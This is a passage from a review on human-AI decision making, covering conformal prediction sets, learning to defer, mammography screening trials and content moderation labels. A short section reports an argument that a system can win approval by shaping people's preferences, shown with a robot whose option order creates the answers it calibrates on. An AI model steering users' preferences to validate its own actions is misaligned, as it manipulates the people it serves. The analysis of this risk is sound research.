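|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photo | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, sets with equal coverage across groups helped those groups less equally than ordinary conformal sets did. The proposed explanation is that ordinary sets cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often, so equalising coverage means enlarging the sets for hard groups and shrinking them for easy ones. People do better with small sets, so the easy groups gain more. In the photo task, equalising coverage cut the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, but increased the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 options to 3.16.

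The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The largest ratio between groups can never be below 1, so chance alone tends to raise it, particularly with four age groups. The 9% fall for older people was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues reasonably cite the consistency across tasks as their main support, but if the two conformal methods were equivalent, equal coverage would still come out worse in all three tasks one time in eight.

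They recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead, but the trial didn't test sets designed that way, and one of its results counts against the recommendation. For the biographies, the average set sizes for women and men differed by only 0.01 options under the method with a fixed average size, yet the benefit was as unequal as with equal coverage. Until someone tests the recommendation directly, it is safer to measure how accurate people are for each group, since neither coverage nor set size is a reliable substitute.

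### Several rounds of conversation

A single list gives the person one chance to reconsider. Noorani and colleagues, whose method lets users define what counts as harm, tested a longer exchange on 50 people. (In their medical experiment, a language model played the doctor, so there were no human participants.) In each of 20 trials, a participant saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many triangles, stars or other shapes it contained, giving a range of three numbers. An AI assistant that had analysed a noisy copy of the image then offered its own set of numbers. The participant looked again for half a second and revised the guess, the assistant offered a second set, and the participant gave a final range.

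With one version of the assistant, people whose starting range included the right number dropped it 5.1% of the time when the assistant's sets kept it and 35.3% when a set left it out. With another version, people who started without the right number ended up with it in 35.8% of trials when the assistant offered it and 6.4% when it did not. Some of these gaps may exist because the assistant failed on harder images, where people would have wavered anyway. But the researchers also randomly assigned people to assistants with stricter or looser limits on harm, and people given the looser limit gave up right answers more often.

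The 35.8% is another measure of how far people fall short of the ideal helper. An assistant meant to correct these participants showed them a set containing the right number, and nearly two thirds still did not give it as their final answer.

### How deferral changes the expert

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, argue that deferral changes the expert's accuracy by changing the mix of cases she sees. A classifier tends to be unsure about kinds of cases that are rare in its training data, so it defers a larger share of them. When the researchers removed examples of one class of galaxy from the training images, that class's share of the deferred images rose from 51% to 90% with the realizable-consistent surrogate, and from 46% to 67% with the method that compares confidence.

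The effect may be milder in natural data. In a collection of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images, and systems that deferred 10% of all images deferred between 38% and 48% of that class. If the test images had the same mix, the rarer class would have made up only about 12% to 15% of the deferred X-rays, so the expert would see a more even mix than in the full set.

To find out how a lopsided mix affects people, the researchers had 226 volunteers each sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". The pictures came from those that the surrogate method had deferred, but the researchers set the proportions themselves, and no system was deferring cases to the volunteers during the experiment. The volunteers did not learn whether their answers were right.

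| Mix of pictures | Right on smooth | Right on non-smooth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures can be calculated from the others.) People did worse on whichever kind was common and better on the rare kind. When both kinds are weighted equally, the three groups had nearly the same accuracy, about 75%, 74% and 72%. Overall accuracy fell because the common kind came up nine times as often as the rare kind.

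Going by the figures in the table, people in the group with 90% smooth galaxies must have answered "non-smooth" about 43% of the time, when the true share was 10%. They seem to have expected something close to an even split. This fits the explanation that Pesenti and colleagues favour, which they call the test-taker's effect. A student who has answered "A" five times in a row starts to doubt the next "A", because she expects the answers to vary. Research on airport screening and mammography would suggest the opposite result, since people who search for something rare tend to miss it.

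The direct evidence for the explanation comes from an analysis the researchers call exploratory. In the two lopsided groups, people who changed their answer were wrong more often after a long run of identical answers than after a short one. The reason may be simpler. In a mostly smooth series, most long runs are runs of "smooth", so the change that ends them is usually to "non-smooth", which is seldom right. Many short runs end with a change back to "smooth", which is usually right.

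Whatever the cause, a 10-point drop in accuracy is large enough to change whether the system should defer. Suppose an expert's recorded accuracy is 75% on an even mix of cases, and the classifier is right on 70% of some type of case. The optimal rule sends those cases to her. If the resulting mix lowers her accuracy to 65%, the system should have kept them, but keeping them changes the mix again. The expert's accuracy and the rule depend on each other, but the theorems on consistency treat her accuracy as given. The simplest remedy that Pesenti and colleagues suggest is to tell experts that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed, but they have not yet tested it.

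How a system hands over a case also matters. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and others, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), in which showing people the model's prediction anchored their judgement and affected their performance. This is a particular worry with deferral, because the system defers the cases where its own answer is least worth following. Telling the expert only that the system has deferred would give her no answer to anchor on. The same review also cites Hemmer and others (2023), who found that people who worked on cases a model had deferred could feel more capable and more satisfied than people who worked on randomly chosen ones.

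### Paid volunteers and recorded answers

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers doing tasks that needed no expertise, and many were young. In the trial with lists of three and its further tests, 407 of the 600 people were in their twenties. The photo-sorting experiment cost £7,150 with such volunteers, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say a study of that size with doctors would be far more expensive. A radiologist may be better than a volunteer at spotting that a set lacks the right diagnosis. If so, the advantage of making people choose from the set could shrink or disappear.

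The volunteers also had some unusual advantages. In both trials by Cresswell and colleagues, they learned the right answer after each case, so they could work out how far to trust the sets. A moderator or a doctor may wait weeks for that information or never get it. The sessions were also short, so they provide little evidence about whether someone who answers a robot's questions every day for a year still reads the options.

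Accuracy is an incomplete measure of decision quality, even when nobody disputes the recorded answer. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees signs that usually mean melanoma and acts on them, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Her decision was good given what she knew, but a trial that scores diagnoses would count it as an error. It would also give a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless referral.

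In these trials, the experimenters knew the answer to every question, and the participants had to work it out. When a robot asks a user which bowl she wants for her soup, the user knows the answer. People probably answer questions about what they want more reliably than they name emotions in strangers' comments, but these experiments did not measure this.

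## Evidence from deployed systems and clinical records

In breast cancer screening, trained radiologists take the difficult cases, and a biopsy can settle whether a suspicious finding was cancer. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Most mammograms show no sign of disease and radiologists are scarce, so there is a strong case for letting software allocate their time.

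The two strongest studies are a randomised trial in Sweden and a very large observational study in Germany. Both used plain thresholds on a risk score, and a radiologist still looked at every image. The evidence for learned deferral, where the software decides some cases alone, comes from testing it on old records.

### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also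 marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after reading the image themselves.

The main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*, needed two more years of follow-up. These are cancers that screening does not detect and that are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are the natural test of this routing rule, because a cancer missed for lack of a second reader may later appear as an interval cancer. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the rates in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

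| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The ratio of interval cancers between the groups was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the fall could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, since the upper limit was an 18% increase.

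Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises with every extra detection, even of a cancer that would never have caused harm. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the number had stayed at 93, the 76 additional detections alone would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%, which is most of the gain seen with AI. However, 53 of the 76 were invasive cancers, mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and Hernström and colleagues reasonably regard these as worth finding early.

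The trial also can't separate the routing from the other help that radiologists received. Taking away a second reader is unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the extra detections probably came from the scores and marks. What MASAI tested is the whole package, in one region, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists and one make of mammography machine. (The software failed on 342 examinations, which then got the usual two readers. A deployed router needs a fallback of this kind.)

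### Two thresholds in German screening

The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software, from the company Vara, applied two thresholds. It tagged the 57% of examinations that scored below the lower threshold as "normal". For the 1.5% that scored above the upper threshold, it had a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, the software showed the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. It gave no assessment of the remaining examinations. The developers call this approach *decision referral*, although in PRAIM the radiologists made every decision.

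In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination instead of being randomly assigned to use it. Some read all the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the others, partly because the new viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together. The comparison group therefore received a disproportionate share of suspicious cases, and Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis plan.

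Their new analysis estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given the pair of readers and the tag, and gave most weight to examinations that could have gone either way. Suppose one pair used the AI viewer for 90 of 100 "normal" examinations. Each of the 90 then counts as 0.1 and each of the other 10 as 0.9, so both groups get a total weight of 9. The weighting changed the results considerably:

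| | AI, unweighted | No AI, unweighted | AI, weighted | No AI, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After weighting, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls appear 16% higher with AI before weighting and slightly lower after it, so the claim that AI did not add false alarms depends on the statistical correction. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data and on a placebo comparison where the true effect should be zero. The placebo estimate was close to zero, at 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

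More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. This mix is less favourable than in MASAI, and Eisemann and colleagues say overdiagnosis remains an open question.

In PRAIM, the software's safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts concerned real cancers, and finding out will take years of follow-up.

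The "normal" tag seems to have affected reading too. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists did the final reading in a viewer without the AI, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had rated normal, or 23 per 100,000. This difference is what we would expect if a reassuring label makes people look less carefully, but the cancer counts are small and the readers were not the same, so it may not be an effect of the tag.

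Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared these examinations alone, with nobody reading them. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%, detection would still have been 16.7% above the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. They call the scenario "fictitious", and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as before. That assumption may not hold, because the cancer rate in those images would have risen from 6.2 to 14.2 per 1,000, and the galaxy experiment of Pesenti and colleagues suggests that a change in the mix of cases can alter an expert's accuracy.

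### Deferral replayed on old records

PRAIM grew out of a simulation. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), whose work Vara funded, applied two thresholds to past mammograms from the German programme. They chose the thresholds on validation data by looking at the combined accuracy of software and radiologists. The final test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data:

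| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Software on confident cases, radiologist on the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The software was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the two together were better than either alone. This was possible because the software was very accurate when it was confident. It correctly cleared 63% of examinations as normal.

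CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, is closer to learning to defer. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) present it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Like other two-stage methods, it leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. It uses past cases with a known outcome and a recorded clinical decision to estimate whether clinicians or the model did better at each confidence score, and it defers in the ranges where clinicians did better. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the weight given to missed cancers relative to false alarms. The resulting rule is an estimate of the optimal deferral rule that uses only the confidence score instead of the whole image.

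The main test used records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two readers, with a third opinion where needed, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. With one setting, CoDoC matched their sensitivity (68.3%) and raised specificity to 96.9%. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. (The paper's summary says that false positives fell by 25%, though the two specificities imply about a fifth.)

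On the British records, where data were plentiful, CoDoC gave nearly identical results to a search for the best thresholds, the method Leibig and colleagues used. CoDoC did better on a small American data set with few cancers, because it smooths its estimates, so individual cases affect them less.

Deferral did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false positives for three of the systems but did no better than the software alone for the two most accurate. To check whether a better rule existed for those two, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral ranges and train on the test cases, but even then there was almost no improvement. Radiologists were presumably still right on some cases that these systems got wrong, but those cases couldn't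 be identified from the confidence score.

No patient's care depended on CoDoC in these tests. Google DeepMind (2023) called the setting "hypothetical", and Dvijotham and colleagues write that prospective studies must confirm the benefit.

### Why results on records can fail in use

A simulation on records has to assume how people will behave. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident judgement by the software, including the mistakes, but radiologists in PRAIM rejected more than half of the safety-net alerts. Leibig and colleagues also did not model radiologists switching software partway through a morning's work.

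Records also lack some outcomes. If the software flags a woman whom both readers cleared, there is no biopsy to check the flag against, and she is recorded as healthy unless a cancer appeared later. A real early detection can therefore look like a false alarm. Leibig and colleagues left out interval cancers, so they measured sensitivity only on cancers found by double reading, and cancers that both readers missed did not affect the software's score. The British records are much more complete on outcomes because they include 39 months of follow-up.

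New cases may also differ from the old ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of another Google system, first on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services and then on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites. On the past mammograms, its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and its specificity was slightly lower. In live use the data had shifted, and the threshold needed recalibration. The live test did not affect anyone's care, so it revealed this before the threshold could do any harm.

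An update to the software can have a similar effect. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. A clinic that installs the new version and still sends only exams scoring 10 to two readers is no longer following the rule that the trial tested, even though the higher share looks like an improvement. With both versions, about 55% of interval cancers had scored below 10, so most of the cancers that readers had missed would have gone to a single reader.

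None of these systems uses a conformal prediction set to decide when to ask a human, although Vara's lower threshold is almost the same as one that conformal prediction would set using only patients with cancer. Leibig and colleagues chose the threshold so that 97% of the cancers in their validation data scored above it. With 1,000 calibration cancers and a target miss rate of 3%, the conformal version would leave 29 below the threshold instead of 30. Its guarantee would hold only for new cancers that resemble the calibration cancers, all of which radiologists had found. It would not cover cancers that radiologists tend to miss, and it would no longer hold after a shift like the one in Britain.

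Even a correct estimate of saved readings can overstate the work saved. Roy, Sossavi and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed ways of using AI and concluded that triage consistently halves reading. Replacing the second reader with software, by contrast, may just move the work to the meetings that settle disagreements. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (2026) found that halving the reading in Norway would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because reading an examination takes 30 to 60 seconds and they have many other duties. At that speed, the 48,000 readings saved in MASAI amount to 400 to 800 hours, over about 20 months and four sites.

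### Automatic removals and appeals

Online platforms go further than the screening programmes by letting software remove some posts before any person reviews them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to publish regular reports that describe their automated moderation, give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, and state how many decisions they reversed after complaints. Readers cannot tell from these reports whether a platform routes posts by a plain threshold or by a trained rejector.

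Appeal outcomes are also hard to turn into an error rate. Suppose software removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 2,000 of the removals, and reviewers restore 600 posts. The platform has reversed 30% of the appealed decisions but only 0.6% of all removals. The true error rate is probably between these figures, since people appeal mostly when they think they have a good case, but many people with a good case don't appeal.

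A reversal also shows only that a second judgement differed from the first. If any given reviewer has a 70% chance of removing each post in a borderline batch, a second reviewer who hears appeals against the first's removals will restore 30% of those posts on average, even if both apply the rules as well as they can. Software that replaced the first reviewer could have the same reversal rate and be no less accurate.

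Reversal rates for automatic and human decisions do not show which are more accurate, because a platform that routes posts well sends the borderline ones to people. Human decisions will then be reversed more often, even if people are the better judges. A fairer test would take a random sample of automatic removals, including those nobody appealed, and have two reviewers judge each post independently. If the reviewers disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with the software, the reversals are weak evidence that the software made mistakes.

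## What the guarantees mean when there is no agreed right answer

Coverage and the system loss in learning to defer both depend on the label, but their definitions don't specify where the label comes from. The source hardly matters for the bowls in the microwave example. For value-laden questions, a 90% guarantee can mean very different things depending on whose answers the developer records as labels.

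### Where the label comes from

Sometimes the label is one person's unstated preference. In Ren and colleagues' block-and-bowl simulations, the user already knew the goal before the robot asked, so asking could reveal the right answer. They also tested a two-armed robot on only ambiguous instructions. One user asked for a mango without telling the robot where she was standing. With a target of 85%, the planner chose correctly in 84% of cases and asked for help in 92%. Asking that often would be excessive for clear instructions, but here the user had information the robot needed.

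The box of letters is different because the people affected disagree. The family has no single preference, so the label will be the answer of whoever the developer asked, or perhaps a majority vote. Asking during the task settles the question only because somebody has chosen whom to ask. If the robot asks the user and obeys her, it has completed the task by the standard of the completion guarantee, although her brother would call the result a disaster.

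*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes a similar point about the design of AI systems. It borrows the idea of *parity* from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par if people can compare them but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang had a single decision maker in mind, but the paper extends the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, and argues that weighing the options then becomes a political matter.

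The person the system asks may also have no settled view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the choice difficult. Carelessness can't explain much of this, because in the larger of the two studies the same people were at least 99% consistent on the easy pairs.

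People can defend an answer they did not give. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people rate their agreement with moral statements, then used a concealed paper slip to reverse the meaning of two of the statements. When participants read out and explained their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and they often argued coherently for it. But they corrected almost half of the reversals, and noticed more of them when their ratings were strong, so the result does not mean they had no views. *Depolarizing American voters* reports correction rates of 12% and 41% in two experiments with different designs, and suggests that people treat their recorded answers as evidence of what they think. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) describe earlier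 findings that people can come to like a rejected option more after an experimenter presents it as their choice.

A robot's question could therefore create the answer it is supposed to discover. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly constructs people's preferences, so a system can win approval for its actions by shaping what people want. Suppose nine in ten users with no settled view choose whichever option the robot lists first. KnowNo lists options in order of confidence, so if its model gives 0.55 to throwing old papers away and 0.45 to keeping them, 90% of the recorded answers will be "throw away". A developer who calibrates on these answers with a target of 85% gets a cut-off of 0.55. Only "throw away" meets it, so the robot stops asking and throws the papers away. Its coverage is 90%, but coverage would also be 90% if the model had slightly favoured keeping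 the papers and the robot kept them.

Asking the same people the same question more than once can help a developer find out why they disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated judgements can separate the ambiguity of a question from stable differences between people or groups and from changes in context. Suppose 70% of users in a survey want a post to stay up and 30% want it removed. The population may be divided, with each person always giving the same answer, or everyone may waver, each giving the first answer 70% of the time. A single survey can't distinguish these cases. In a second survey, everyone in the divided population would repeat their answer, but only 58% of the wavering population would (0.7² + 0.3²).

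Participants in the kidney study mostly disagreed with each other, though their own answers also varied somewhat. On one pair of patients, the answers split 53% to 47%, but participants chose the patient they individually favored 86% of the time on average. Choosing by coin toss would give about 59% on this measure over 20 repetitions.

### A 70/30 split of opinion

Suppose 70% of the divided population would keep each borderline post and 30% would remove it. The platform's model has learned this split exactly, so it gives 0.70 to "keep" and 0.30 to "remove".

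If the developer labels posts by majority vote, the label is always "keep". Every calibration score is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so q̂ is 0.30, and a prediction set includes only options with a confidence of at least 0.70. Every set therefore contains only "keep". Coverage is 100% and the system never asks anyone, yet every set omits the view held by 30% of users. Calibrating on majority labels removes this disagreement from the prediction sets, even though the model estimated the split exactly.

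Suppose each calibration case is now one user's judgement of one post, and the label is that user's verdict. About 30% of the labels are "remove", and each of these has a score of 0.70. At a coverage target of 90%, the cutoff q̂ rises to 0.70, so every prediction set contains both options and the system asks about every post.

A model with less accurate scores could meet the same target in a way that is worse for the minority. If its sets always contain the majority's view and contain the minority's two times in three, coverage is

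0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9.

On the remaining third of posts, the prediction set contains only "keep", so the system keeps the post without asking a human, against the wishes of 30% of users. The marginal coverage guarantee can still hold because it is an average over everyone.

Including both views in the set doesn't satisfy both groups either, because the post will stay up or come down for everybody. Suppose the system asks one user at random and does what she says. With probability 0.7 she keeps the post, which 30% of users oppose, and with probability 0.3 she removes it, which 70% oppose. On average, 42% of users disagree with the outcome, compared with 30% if the system had kept every post without asking. Yet if the label is the verdict of the user asked, every decision made by asking counts as correct.

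### When the expert's verdict is the label

The choice of label affects deferral even more. Suppose the platform can send each post to a moderator drawn at random from a group with the same 70/30 split of opinion. The optimal rule is to defer when the moderator is at least as likely as the classifier to match the label.

| Label | p | e | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moderator's own verdict | 0.70 | 1.00 | Defer every post |
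| The majority's verdict | 1.00 | 0.70 | Never defer |
| The verdict of another user, drawn at random | 0.70 | 0.58 | Never defer |

The posts and opinions are the same in every row. When the label is the moderator's own verdict, she is right by definition, and no classifier can do better. When the label is another user's verdict, she matches it only 58% of the time, because that is how often two random people agree.

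Deferring every post would defeat the purpose of the system, so the platform would probably add a cost c for the moderator's time, as Mozannar and Sontag allow. If the moderator's own verdict is the label, the system defers when p ≤ 1 − c, which is Chow's rule again. At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so the system defers all of these posts. At c = 0.35 it is 0.65, and the system keeps them all up. Whether the minority's view can affect a decision therefore depends on the cost of the moderator's time.

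This rule makes sense for a user choosing her own soup bowl, because she is the authority on what she wants and sparing her an interruption is a good reason for the system to guess. It makes less sense for a moderator deciding what other people can read, because defining the moderator as always right hides other people's disagreement.

### Unlisted options and unfamiliar choices

Coverage applies only to the options on the list. If the list for the letters contains only "keep" and "throw away", the set can't include giving the box to the brother or sealing it for ten years. KnowNo's extra option, "an option not listed here", helps a user who already has another action in mind, but not one who would have welcomed a compromise and didn't think of it. If the people who labelled the calibration cases also settled for the less bad of two options, their answers were recorded as correct. High coverage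 would then show only that the sets contain what people choose from a poor list.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which is least likely for choices that people seldom face. Most people clear out a dead parent's papers only once or twice, so a calibration set for household robots will include many choices about bowls and perhaps none about boxes of letters. If such rare choices make up 2% of all cases, the prediction sets could leave out the right option every time, and overall coverage would fall by at most 2 percentage points. Reweighting can make the system ask about a type of case that was very rare in calibration, but only if somebody has recognised that the new case belongs to that type.

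A system can be tested on unfamiliar cases when the tester knows the right answers. Liang and colleagues assembled 100 new scenes and instructions to check how well their robot planner performed when conditions changed, and they could mark its choices because they had decided which actions were valid. To test a system on a moral question that nobody has faced before, a tester would have to make up both the question and its correct answer.

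### Separate calibration for each person or group

A developer could respond to the 70/30 example by giving each group of users its own threshold. The theorem holds within any group she fixes in advance, so sets calibrated for people who usually want posts removed would contain their view at least 90% of the time. She could even calibrate for each person. This works well for decisions that affect only one user, such as what appears in that user's feed.

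There is some support for modelling people separately. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites a study by Davani and others (2022) in which models of individual annotators recovered minority views that majority labels had lost. However, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models make better predictions for people who agree more with others. Having more labels from a person was not significantly associated with better predictions for that person. (The evidence is correlational.)

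Calibrating separately for each person would give people with unpopular opinions the promised coverage, but only with larger prediction sets. The system would then question them more often than it questions others. It would also need many answers from each person before it could calibrate.

Calibrating for one person also assumes that the person's answers are stable. For the kidney pair with the 53/47 split, a system that always predicted each participant's usual choice would have been right only 86% of the time. To reach 90%, it would have to ask the participant in some cases, and it would treat the answer as correct even if the same person would have answered differently the next day.

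When people share a decision, using a separate threshold for each person reproduces their disagreement. The user's set might contain only "throw away" and her brother's only "keep". Both sets can have valid coverage guarantees, but the two of them still have to make one decision about the box.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) uses conformal scores more modestly, to profile annotators and models in content moderation and find patterns in how the models diverge from individual people. These patterns can show a developer whose judgements a model tends to miss before she decides whose judgements should count.

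### Covering the spread of opinion

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, keep the disagreement in the calibration data instead of replacing it with a majority vote. Their method has three steps:

1. For each calibration case, turn the experts' opinions into *plausibilities* that add up to 1. If seven out of ten experts choose an option, its plausibility is 0.7.
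2. Draw one or more labels for the case at random, using the plausibilities as probabilities.
3. Compute the cut-off from the scores of all the drawn labels, and build prediction sets in the usual way.

They tested it on photographs of 1,949 cases of skin conditions that dermatologists often disagreed about, with 419 possible conditions. When calibrated on the top-voted condition with a target of 73%, the sets contained that condition about 73% of the time, but they contained only 62% of the experts' opinions, measured by average plausibility. Drawing ten labels per case raised this figure to 73%, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The larger sets included relevant conditions that the smaller ones had missed, such as a melanoma that experts had listed in one case.

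If a developer draws one label per case, the ordinary theorem applies and coverage of the drawn labels is at least 1 − ε, but the result depends on which labels were drawn. Drawing several labels per case makes the result steadier. However, ten labels for the same photograph are not exchangeable with the single label of a new case, so the proof guarantees only 1 − 2ε. For the 73% target, the guarantee falls to 46%, far below the coverage in the experiment. Stutz and colleagues recover almost the full guarantee by setting aside some of the calibration cases for a correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows how to guarantee 1 − ε while using all the labels, by replacing the rank-based p-values in the proof with e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid when averaged.

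In the 70/30 example, drawing labels from the plausibilities has the same effect as using each person's own verdict. The sets can no longer leave out the minority's view on every post, but they can still reach 90% coverage by including it on only two posts in three. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that in an ambiguous case a set may contain only some of the plausible answers.

The developer also has to choose how to combine the opinions. The dermatologists ranked the conditions they considered possible, and the rule gave full weight to a first place and half weight to a second. Suppose one doctor ranks eczema first and psoriasis second, while another lists only psoriasis. Eczema gets a weight of 1 and psoriasis 1.5, so their plausibilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Counting only first places would make them equal. Stutz and colleagues don't claim their rule is the best, and they point out that calibrating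 on a majority vote also relies on an assumption, which is usually unstated.

In one respect, the method suits value-laden questions better than medical ones. The dermatologists' opinions stand in for a diagnosis that an invasive test might settle, and all of them could be wrong. For the posts, the developer wants to represent what users think, though a prediction set that does this well still doesn't determine whether the post should stay up.

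### Asking more than one person

If asking one random user is too arbitrary, the system could consult several and follow the majority. With three users, the chance of keeping the post rises from 70% to 78%, and with nine it is 90%. The average share of users who disagree with the outcome falls from 42% to 39% and then to 34%. With still more users it approaches 30%, the figure for a system that keeps every post without asking. Consulting more people thus makes the outcome less random, but it also makes the minority lose more consistently. (People who can talk to one another may do better than this, because they may find a compromise that was not on the list.)

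Learning to defer to several experts doesn't solve the problem either. If, in the setting of Mao and colleagues, the penalty for choosing an expert is that expert's disagreement with the majority label, the system will choose the expert who agrees with the majority most often. Suppose three moderators match the majority verdict on 95%, 80% and 60% of posts, and these rates are the same for every type of post. Every deferred post goes to the first moderator, and none goes to the third, whose views differ most from the majority. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists extensions of the method, including deferral to a population of experts. A larger pool would not help the minority if the loss still penalised disagreement with the majority label.

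A developer can instead decide explicitly whose opinions should count. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* describes *jury learning*, a method by Gordon and others (2022) that models every annotator and lets the operator set the weight of each demographic group. Suppose the borderline posts are about a group that makes up 20% of users. In that group, 90% want the posts removed, compared with 15% of everyone else, which gives the same 30% overall. A jury that mirrors all users would keep the posts. If the group had half the seats, 52.5% of the jury would vote for removal. The two juries reach opposite decisions from the same opinions, and no coverage theorem determines which jury the operator should use.

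*Pluralistic alignment*, which the same paper credits to Sorensen and others (2024), is the broader aim of building AI systems that represent diverse human values instead of a majority consensus. This aim is a reason to look beyond the majority, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

Philosophers discuss a related problem called moral uncertainty, in which a person is unsure which moral view is right. She can follow the view she finds most probable, which resembles a majority vote, or she can weigh each view's probability by how much is at stake according to that view. Suppose 30% of people consider keeping a post a loss of 10, and the other 70% consider removing it a loss of 2. If these shares serve as the probabilities, keeping the post has a weighted loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and removing it has a weighted loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the post should come down. Unlike a vote, this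 calculation takes strong objections into account. But it requires a common scale for the losses, and people who disagree about the post are likely to disagree about the scale as well.

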